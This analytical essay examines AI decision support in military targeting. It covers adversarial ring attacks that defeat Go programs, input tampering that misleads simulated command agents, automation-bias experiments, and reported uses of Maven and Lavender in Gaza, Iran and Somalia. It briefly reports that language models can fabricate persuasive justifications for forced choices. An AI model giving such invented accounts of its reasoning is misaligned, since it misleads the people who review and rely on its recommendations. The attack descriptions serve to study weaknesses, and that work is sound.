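In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. One of the network's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo has the relevant information and still blunders. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which ring shapes are rare. They think a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant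 design changes.

The repairs helped somewhat, and more search makes the defended programs harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, the Go researchers' own summary, reports that the ring attack wins only 27 percent of games against the December 2023 version when it searches 65,536 positions per move. The attackers also had an advantage that an enemy might lack, since they could run KataGo's network on any position. But one of Wang's colleagues, a strong Go player, learned the trick from game records alone and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People have since used it against several other Go programs.

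Simulated command-and-control agents have a related weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained agents on two battle scenarios, one of them a version of TigerClaw, then tampered with the information the agents received. Changes small enough for a person to overlook often made the agents' decisions much worse. For instance, agents sent units to places with no enemy. Fully trained agents were more sensitive than partly trained ones. The simulated attacker could examine the network and alter its inputs, which is a strong assumption in a war. Still, the agents' high scores under normal conditions did not reveal the weakness.

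### The objection that officers are opaque too

People are aware of only a small part of what their brains do, as Gurnee and colleagues note, and they often explain a decision with reasons they thought of afterwards. Armies deal with this by assessing officers through examinations, exercises and service records, without inspecting their brains. A defender of decision support can argue that software should be judged the same way, and that it is easier to test than a person. Testers can run it on a million cases, or repeat one case with only one fact changed. In Go, testing revealed a blind spot that nobody had found by examining the network.

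Good tests are probably enough for a narrow task with stable conditions and answers that people can check, such as sorting photographs that an analyst will look at anyway. Targeting and planning differ from such tasks in four respects.

Commanders share a background with the officers they supervise, so they know how a tired or overconfident officer goes wrong and can assume that certain mistakes will not happen. A teacher whose student beats professionals at Go would not think to test whether the student notices a surrounded ring of stones, because amateurs learn this easily. People who test AI systems and rely on their sense of what people find difficult will tend to leave out such cases.

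An officer is also answerable to a superior, who can ask follow-up questions, compare the answers with what the officer knew at the time, and punish a lie. Officers do rationalise, but they risk their careers if their account proves false. A language model can answer follow-up questions too, but it has no career to lose, and its answers may be as unrelated to the actual cause of its output as its first explanation. Its developers can answer for how they trained and tested it, but they usually cannot say why it recommended one plan over another.

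Copies of a program make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 headquarters each have an officer with a 5 percent chance of falling for a certain decoy. If their errors are independent, on average one is fooled, and the chance that all 20 are fooled is practically zero. If all 20 instead rely on one program that has a 5 percent chance of having a blind spot for this decoy, the average is still one, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are fooled. Officers from the same school also share some errors, but developers can repair every copy of a program at once, while a school can't correct all its graduates at once. Until the program is repaired, an enemy who has found the blind spot can exploit it everywhere. Buying from several vendors would help only in part, since Go programs by different teams shared the ring weakness.

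The last difference concerns conditions outside the tests. A clean test record does not show what the software will do when the situation changes, as the two policies that agreed on 200 cases illustrate, and in war the enemy tries to change it. Adversarial testing covers more situations than ordinary testing, but the defended Go programs passed tests against known attacks and then lost to new adversaries. An officer can also fail in a new situation but may notice that something is odd and ask for more time, whereas KataGo still rated its own victory as almost certain.

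The objection therefore shows that testing is necessary and that nobody should demand a complete account of a network's inner workings, but not that a good test record is enough.

### What would be sufficient for a targeting tool

An armed force mainly needs reliable answers to particular questions about a tool, such as whether it recommends against a strike because of the civilians near the target or because of their mobile phones. An interpretation would be enough to answer such questions if it met the following conditions.

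- It predicts new cases. Before they run the software, the analysts write down how its recommendation will change if the phone network fails, and they are right nearly every time.
- Interventions confirm it in the original network. Removing the representation of civilians changes the recommendation as predicted, and removing an unrelated one does not.
- It covers most of the effect. Suppose the presence of civilians lowers the score for a strike from 0.8 to 0.2. If switching off the mechanism that the analysts have identified raises the score to 0.7, the mechanism accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6, or 83 percent. The remaining 17 percent comes from something they have not found.
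- The method fails when it should. Applied to a network with random weights, it finds no concern for civilians.
- It detects planted faults. Given 20 copies of the tool, 10 of them with a hidden blind spot, auditors who don't know which are which find nearly all 10 and accuse few of the others.

None of the methods above has met all five conditions for a targeting tool. The lens of Gurnee and colleagues comes closest on the conditions on interventions and planted faults, but only in language models, and they do not claim that it covers everything. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found no accepted measures of whether an interpretation is faithful or complete, so a buyer would have to decide what "nearly every time" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concluded that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the hoped-for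 benefits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a clear gap remains between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safe behaviour, though it regards the obstacles as open problems rather than fundamental barriers.

Auditors would have to check the five conditions before the armed force deploys the tool and again after every update, because retraining can change what the network has learned.

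## How well people review machine recommendations

Even a tool that passes such an audit will make some wrong recommendations, and armed forces rely on reviewers to catch them. Reviewers may accept wrong advice because it came from a machine, or reject correct advice for the same reason.

### Reliance and automation bias

Relying on a machine is often reasonable. Suppose software identifies 95 percent of aircraft correctly, and an analyst working alone identifies 80 percent. An analyst who always follows the software makes 5 mistakes in 100 instead of 20, which is sensible if nothing shows which answers are wrong. It becomes automation bias if a photograph of the aircraft plainly contradicts the software and the analyst doesn't look. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, and the opposite,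 algorithm aversion, as preferring one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might overlook an ambulance because the software didn't mark it. Experiments mostly measure errors of commission, since researchers only need to give wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

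Both over-reliance on automated systems and aversion to them have led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003, which killed three people, in which a Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected that output.

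### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

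People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was highest, at 25 percent, for people with a moderate background and lowest, at 16 percent, for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence in what they know. But these figures include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a high rate does not establish automation bias. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers more often than those with perfect scores, which was reasonable given their practice results.

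Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They calculated error rates using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer from what they saw.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
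| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong (adjusted for background) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last row is probably a poor measure of aversion. About half the advice was right, so if cadets had rejected correct advice in 44 percent of all rounds, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. They counted 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 of the experimental conditions ≈ 524). A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count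 as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the software.

The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing. If anything, the comparison is biased against the cadets, because people who are usually right at first have more right answers that wrong advice could change.

Why the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think their military and AI training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed it. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background did not remove the difference between the groups, and neither factor had a measurable effect of its own.

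Cadets and civilians expressed almost the same trust in AI but followed wrong advice at very different rates, which is a reason for caution about surveys of attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in a series of invented AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.59 for the least precise, and 0.47 for those that caused the most civilian casualties. Lushenko takes the results as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The officers' preferences seem sensible, but the survey did not test whether they would notice a wrong recommendation, because they rated only descriptions of systems.

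### Strike decisions

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers operate a simulated remote weapon. Each trainee watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels that looked like the output of image-recognition software. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

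A correct label could have improved many of the trainees' decisions. In one series of clips, a person approached friendly soldiers with a rifle or a camera. If the estimates for the sharper version of these clips are read as an ordinary logistic model, they imply about 93 percent correct decisions with the rifle and only 29 percent with the camera, meaning that most trainees shot the person with the camera. However, the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect of the label, such as an increase from 29 to 38 percent in correct decisions.

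Dobos and colleagues warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led the trainees to ignore all of them. They also suspect that people prefer to rely on what they can see for themselves. An officer who reviews a file with a score and a summary cannot do this.

The study that most closely reproduces real targeting software is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a detailed replica of a system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, and that the difference was largest when the expected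 collateral damage was high. The experimenters found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But a reviewer who is reluctant to approve may still be bad at finding errors. For example, a reviewer who approves 70 percent of human recommendations and 60 percent of the software's is averse to the software. If the reviewer approves the software's right and wrong recommendations at the same 60 percent rate, this caution blocks some attacks but doesn't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

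### From cadets and civilians to targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Kahn and Horowitz's later results with cadets count against that argument. If cadets follow wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, an armed force cannot use a civilian sample to estimate its own error rate.

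The cadets' rate cannot be assumed to hold for wartime reviewers either. The whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show how a reviewer performs hours into a shift, and no one would die if the cadets were wrong. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers. Wartime reviewers may also have far less time per decision, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza were probably incorrect.

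Comparisons within a sample are more likely than absolute rates to carry over to other groups. If cadets miss more errors with one display than with another, that is a reason to test both on targeting staff, even if the staff miss errors at quite different rates. None of these experiments combined serving targeting staff, a realistic workload and a known set of wrong recommendations.

### Explanations and confidence displays

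In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the difference between human and machine sources. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features also led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if it is selective, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
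|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% |
| Explanation A | 90% | 50% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 20% |

Both explanations raise overall acceptance because most recommendations are right. Explanation A only persuades people, while B also helps them find errors. If a vendor reports only that users accept more recommendations or trust the software more, a buyer cannot tell which kind of explanation the software gives.

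An explanation is most likely to help a reviewer judge a recommendation if it includes something the reviewer can check against another source. For example, if the explanation is "Launcher seen at this crossroads at 04:10", an analyst can look for a later image of the crossroads. If it is "High similarity to known launch sites", the analyst has nothing specific to check and can only decide whether to believe it.

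How well people review recommendations also depends on what they know. In a study for the National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

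Language models can easily produce persuasive explanations. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that the models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. This warning is not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the finding that Claude argued fluently for choices the experimenters had forced on it.

Confidence displays raise a similar problem. In some rounds of the aircraft test, participants read that the aid had been extensively tested, and in others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 85 percent more often for the aid described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Both aids were equally likely to be wrong, so heeding the label could not make anyone more accurate in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign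 of good calibration, which it would be outside the laboratory. A display of "95 percent confidence" helps only if the software is right about 95 percent of the time in cases like the one on the screen. KataGo's estimates did not meet that condition when it faced the adversary.

Even a genuine record of high accuracy can lead people to check a system's recommendations less. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

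### What review adds

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 20 percent of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 percent of the right ones. The reviewer then approves 935 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong, so the share of errors falls only from 10 to 8.6 percent.

With s for the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops and g for the share of right ones let through, as before, the general rule is

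ratio of wrong to right after review = ratio before × (1 − s) / g

Here the ratio before review is 100/900, s = 0.20, and g = 0.95. In the next table, g stays at 0.95 and s varies.

| Wrong recommendations rejected | Wrong ones that pass | Total that pass | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 955 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 55% | 45 | 900 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
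| 91% | 9 | 864 | 1.0% |

If 10 percent of a machine's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 5 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones does not change the share of errors among those accepted. A reviewer who still rejects 5 percent of the correct ones must catch 55 percent of the errors to halve that share, and about 91 percent to reduce it to 1 percent.

Weak review can still be worth having. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 20 percent of the errors prevents 20 wrong attacks but also blocks 45 right ones, or 2.25 for each error caught. A commander who considers an attack on the wrong target worse than missing two or three valid targets should keep the reviewer, but should not treat the remaining 935 recommendations as verified, because 80 of them are wrong.

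As in the earlier example of 500 marked targets, a larger volume of recommendations can cancel the benefit. When reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, 1,250 recommendations are enough to do this, because 125 are wrong and 100 of those pass review. Shereshevsky illustrates the possible change in scale by comparing a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At the same error and detection rates, four wrong recommendations would pass review every day.

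Better software makes fewer errors, but the reviewer rejects more correct recommendations for each error caught. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer catches 2 of them and rejects about 50 correct ones. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that the reviewer would also catch a smaller share of the errors, because people who almost never see an error check less.

The cadets' results do not justify assuming in this calculation that reviewers stop 92 percent of errors. The cadets answered a yes-or-no question and had enough evidence in front of them. The 8.3 percent also counts only cadets whom the advice misled. It leaves out any cadet who independently made the same mistake as the software, even though that wrong answer would still have passed.

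### Proposed remedies

The cadets' results lend some support to training, though no experiment here trained one group and left a comparable group untrained. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice, so a one-day course might increase reliance before it improves judgement. That is speculative, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned. Simply warning users that software can be wrong may make them ignore it when it is right, as perhaps happened with the Australian trainees.

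Forming a judgement before seeing the machine's gives the reviewer something to compare it with. Every participant in the aircraft experiments judged first, so the experiments cannot show how much this helps. The civilians still followed wrong advice 18 percent of the time in rounds where they could have checked, so judging first does not fully prevent the problem. Romeo and Conti's support for independent verification also favours this approach. It takes longer, however, because the analyst has to work through the evidence without the software's conclusion. The restricted menus in the wildfire game avoid this extra work by giving the software more influence over the choice.

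Seeded errors are false recommendations that testers hide in the normal queue. Lyell and Coiera's finding is only indirect evidence that they might keep reviewers alert by making the software seem less reliable. They are more certain to be useful for measuring how well people review. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50, the true detection rate for such errors is probably between 11 and 33 percent, which is enough to show the commander that the review is weak. Testers can also measure errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments could not do, by removing a hospital or a valid target from the display. The seeded errors must resemble real ones, and the system must reliably remove every false target before it reaches a weapon.

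A second reviewer with the same skill, working independently, would reduce the 80 remaining errors to 64 and the error share to 7.3 percent. But if both reviewers rely on the same mislabelled image, the second may catch none of the errors that the first missed. If the second catches none and still rejects 5 percent of the correct recommendations, the error share rises to 9.0 percent, higher than with one reviewer. The second reviewer therefore needs different evidence, and should preferably not know what the first decided. None of these experiments tested second reviewers.

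Slower queues give reviewers more time to check, but there is little evidence on how this affects accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter time limits and less visible aircraft, and they always came last, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A slower queue certainly reduces the number of wrong recommendations approved, because reviewers see fewer recommendations in total. If they see 500 instead of 1,000 and detect errors at the same rate, they approve 40 wrong ones instead of 80, but also about 430 fewer right ones.

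Whether reviewers use extra time to check recommendations depends on how superiors judge their work. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions that value throughput over deliberation narrow a commander's choices long before the commander knows there is a choice to make. A headquarters that keeps judging reviewers by how many files they clear will probably get quick approvals, however much time it allows.

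## The record of use in war

In a war, outsiders rarely learn how many errors reviewers caught, or even which strikes involved AI. They rely on public statements by armed forces, leaks from official inquiries, counts of civilian deaths and accounts from unnamed officers. Most of the notable claims about Gaza and Iran come from unnamed people, so it matters who made each one.

### Gaza

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the reported use of decision support by the Israel Defense Forces since October 2023. The two best-known programs are the Gospel, which reportedly recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. Dorsey and Bo argue that such software increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement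 in legally significant decisions.

The figures people usually cite come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts the magazine +972 published in April 2024. They said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that the army knew that about 10 percent of the marks were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that reviews were so short. Logs showing how long each file stayed open could settle how long the reviews took.

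If the officers are right, the reviewers had a recommendation and one fact that was easy to check, the target's sex. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are men marked correctly, 90 are men marked wrongly, and 10 are women marked wrongly. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex removes the 10 women but approves the 90 men marked wrongly, so the share of errors falls from 10 to 9.1 percent.

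To find the other 90, the reviewer would need the intelligence behind each mark. Phone records, for example, might show that a man had only borrowed a militant's phone. If the software marked someone because his habits resembled a militant's, the reviewer would also need to know which habits counted, and could hardly judge them in 20 seconds. According to the military, analysts have the underlying intelligence, so they could find many such mistakes if they had enough time.

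### Minutes per target

The average time a staff has for each target is

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes on duty ÷ number of targets

Twenty people working 12-hour shifts have 14,400 minutes between them each day, which allows 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and 2.9 minutes at 5,000. To keep 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day, the headquarters would need 100 people.

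These averages are high because they are calculated as if the staff did nothing else and each target needed only one review. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review every target, and the 20 people divide these jobs among them, each review lasts 4.8 minutes at 1,000 targets and just under one minute at 5,000. At 20 seconds a target, a single person could review 2,160 targets in one shift.

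### Maven in the war with Iran

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, says that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven Smart System, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. One of those models is Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has been in a public dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

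In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson said that US Central Command, which runs American operations against Iran, had publicly reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. The command had also said that it used several AI tools and that they had cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds. It had not named Maven or Claude, and Manson relied on separate reporting for both. She added that AI was not necessarily the reason for the high number of strikes.

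Processing a target is also different from attacking it. The 12,000 targets in about 40 days come to roughly 300 a day, or one for every 17 that Maven could reportedly process. The other 16 may have been duplicates, objects that analysts rejected, targets for another day or unused capacity. The figure of 5,000 a day therefore helps to estimate the possible workload at the start of the process, but it is almost no help in estimating how many strikes commanders approved.

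War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This is the average time between strikes, not a measured review time. It equals the time available for each decision if one person decides on every strike in turn, around the clock. But several people can work at once, and planners chose at least some of the first day's targets before the war began.

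Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came round and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He could see little about why the software had flagged them. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Both accounts can be true, because accepting a possible target moves it to the next stage without approving a strike. But if the targeter and the commander each rely on the other to check the target, neither checks it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also doubted that human approval was enough.

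The targeter could inspect the output and, with a recent image, check whether the object was really a howitzer. He could not find out why the software had picked this howitzer over another. The image would probably be enough to catch a misidentified vehicle, if he stopped to look, but it would help less if the software had systematically ranked the wrong kind of target first. GZERO Media's account does not include an error rate for the candidates he accepted, so his repeated clicking may have been justified trust or automation bias.

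### The school in Minab

The strike on the elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war is the best-documented error in an operation that used Maven, but most of the explanation comes from leaks. The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March. In October, officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon's official position was that it was still going on, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, without evidence. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, adds that NPR has confirmed a preliminary internal finding that the United States was responsible.

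The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation that cites more than two dozen current and former officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* all summarise it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The three articles describe the following sequence.

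| Time | What reportedly happened | Basis | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2017 to 2018 | Walls and separate entrances divided the school from a military compound, and a football field appeared | Commercial satellite images | None |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded changes at the site in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials | None |
| Before the war | The site, still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into Maven and came out as a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials | Maven helped to select it |
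| During target selection and review | Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence | Unnamed officials | Staff trusted it too much |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children | Press reports | No evidence that AI made the final decision |

The original error was therefore an old label that people had failed to correct. A planner with a paper list from the same database would have seen the same label, so the strike could plausibly have happened without AI. But if the officials are right, Maven moved the mislabelled school towards the top of the list, and some of the people who should have checked the entry believed that the software would check it. Bloomberg's sources say Pentagon investigators counted this over-reliance on AI among the causes, together with flawed intelligence and outdated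 imagery. Their account is better evidence that AI played a role than the fact that the command was using Maven at the time, but the report they describe is unpublished.

Palantir disputes that its software was to blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may well describe the contract accurately, but it doesn't address the finding that staff reportedly expected a check that Palantir says it never undertook to provide. In terms of the tracing condition, the developers and the users had different ideas of who would catch an outdated record. CNN, however, reported that officials ignored alerts to re-verify old data. Both reports could be right if some staff dismissed the alerts and others, further along, took the lack of an objection to mean the data were sound.

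David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Both statements are consistent with Bloomberg's account, because the person who approved the strike could have had full authority and still believed the building was a naval facility.

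The reviewers could inspect the proposal and at least some of the evidence, including satellite imagery. The Free Press Journal cites a New York Times report that the imagery was about seven years old and did not show the school, but commercial images from 2018 reportedly already showed brightly painted structures and the football field. Perhaps the targeting image was older than reported, or nobody recognised what it showed. In either case, a recent image next to the entry would probably have exposed the error, as would the analyst's note from 2019.

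A view into Maven's internal computation would probably have helped much less. Suppose an interpretation tool had shown that the software ranked the site highly because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That reason would have been sensible but the listing was false, so an officer who looked only for faults in the software's reasoning would have found none.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm fell from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead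 Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). If such a team divided 1,000 targets among its members for one 12-hour shift, ten people would have 7.2 minutes for each target, and one person would have 43 seconds.

The command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software could compare the date of a record with the date of the latest image, or look for playgrounds near a supposed barracks. At Minab it would have helped only if it had access to the newer images or the separate system with the analyst's note. The earlier problem could also recur if staff stop checking because they expect the software to do it.

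Finding the cause of a mistaken strike requires records of what people and software did. War on the Rocks points out that reviewers of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators can reconstruct the Minab database entry similarly. To establish why the school became a target for the first day rather than the second week, they would also need a log of Maven's ranking and the settings behind it.

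### Somalia before and after Maven

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether AI increases or reduces civilian harm in general. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) tried to address that question by looking at Somalia. According to Manson's reporting, the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before its introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, gives these figures.

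| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

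A larger share of strikes harmed civilians after Maven, but chance alone could explain the increase. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians before Maven, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five) afterward. If we treat the strikes as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower after Maven to 17 points higher.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of Maven from the effect of changes in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants (The Intercept, 2020). The Pentagon also moved the authority to approve strikes from the White House down the chain of command (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*).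 Looser rules would probably raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each. According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi's article acknowledges these changes and a greater use of private contractors.

Because the designation came about nine months before Maven, the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. A better comparison would start in March 2017 and look for a change in December, when the rules were already loose. It would include few strikes, but it would keep the effect of the new rules from being attributed to the software.

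Policy also seems to have strongly affected the later strike counts. Al Jazeera's Arabic report *ماذا حدث في جمامي* cites figures from The Guardian of 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and 190 between Trump's return to office and June 2026. The armed forces continued to develop Maven throughout, so the fall under Biden would be hard to explain if the software had been the main cause of the increase after 2017.

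Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed, and the official counts are so low that they would leave almost nothing to compare. US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians on the same day that Amnesty International alleged 14 deaths in five of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2018) reports that in April 2019 the command admitted that a strike a year earlier had killed civilians, which it had denied until then.

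Airwars' numbers are also uncertain. *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. The two minimum counts in the Maven comparison add up to 104 for four years, more than the lower estimate of 91 for the whole campaign. Unless Airwars has revised its records, the comparison probably includes incidents with weaker evidence.

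The biggest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The analysis can therefore compare only time periods, and some strikes after December 2017 may not have involved Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Without fuller disclosure, nobody outside the military can determine what the reviewers of these strikes were able to inspect.

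Shabibi describes one strike in Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was focused on his compound near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

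Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the observers might otherwise never have noticed. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about the people inside it. A commander could have checked the detection against the video and found it accurate, and an explanation of how the network recognises vehicles would have added nothing. Only more information about the occupants, or more time to watch where the car was going, could have exposed the error.

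### Evidence that the tools protected civilians

Supporters of Maven claim it makes war more precise. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no figures. Manson writes that many of those who built Maven were motivated by having watched the United States bring enormous firepower to Iraq and Afghanistan without always being able to put it in the right place. Better intelligence should help with that, but the early software was often poor. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions with less than 30 percent accuracy, and at times less than 10 percent.

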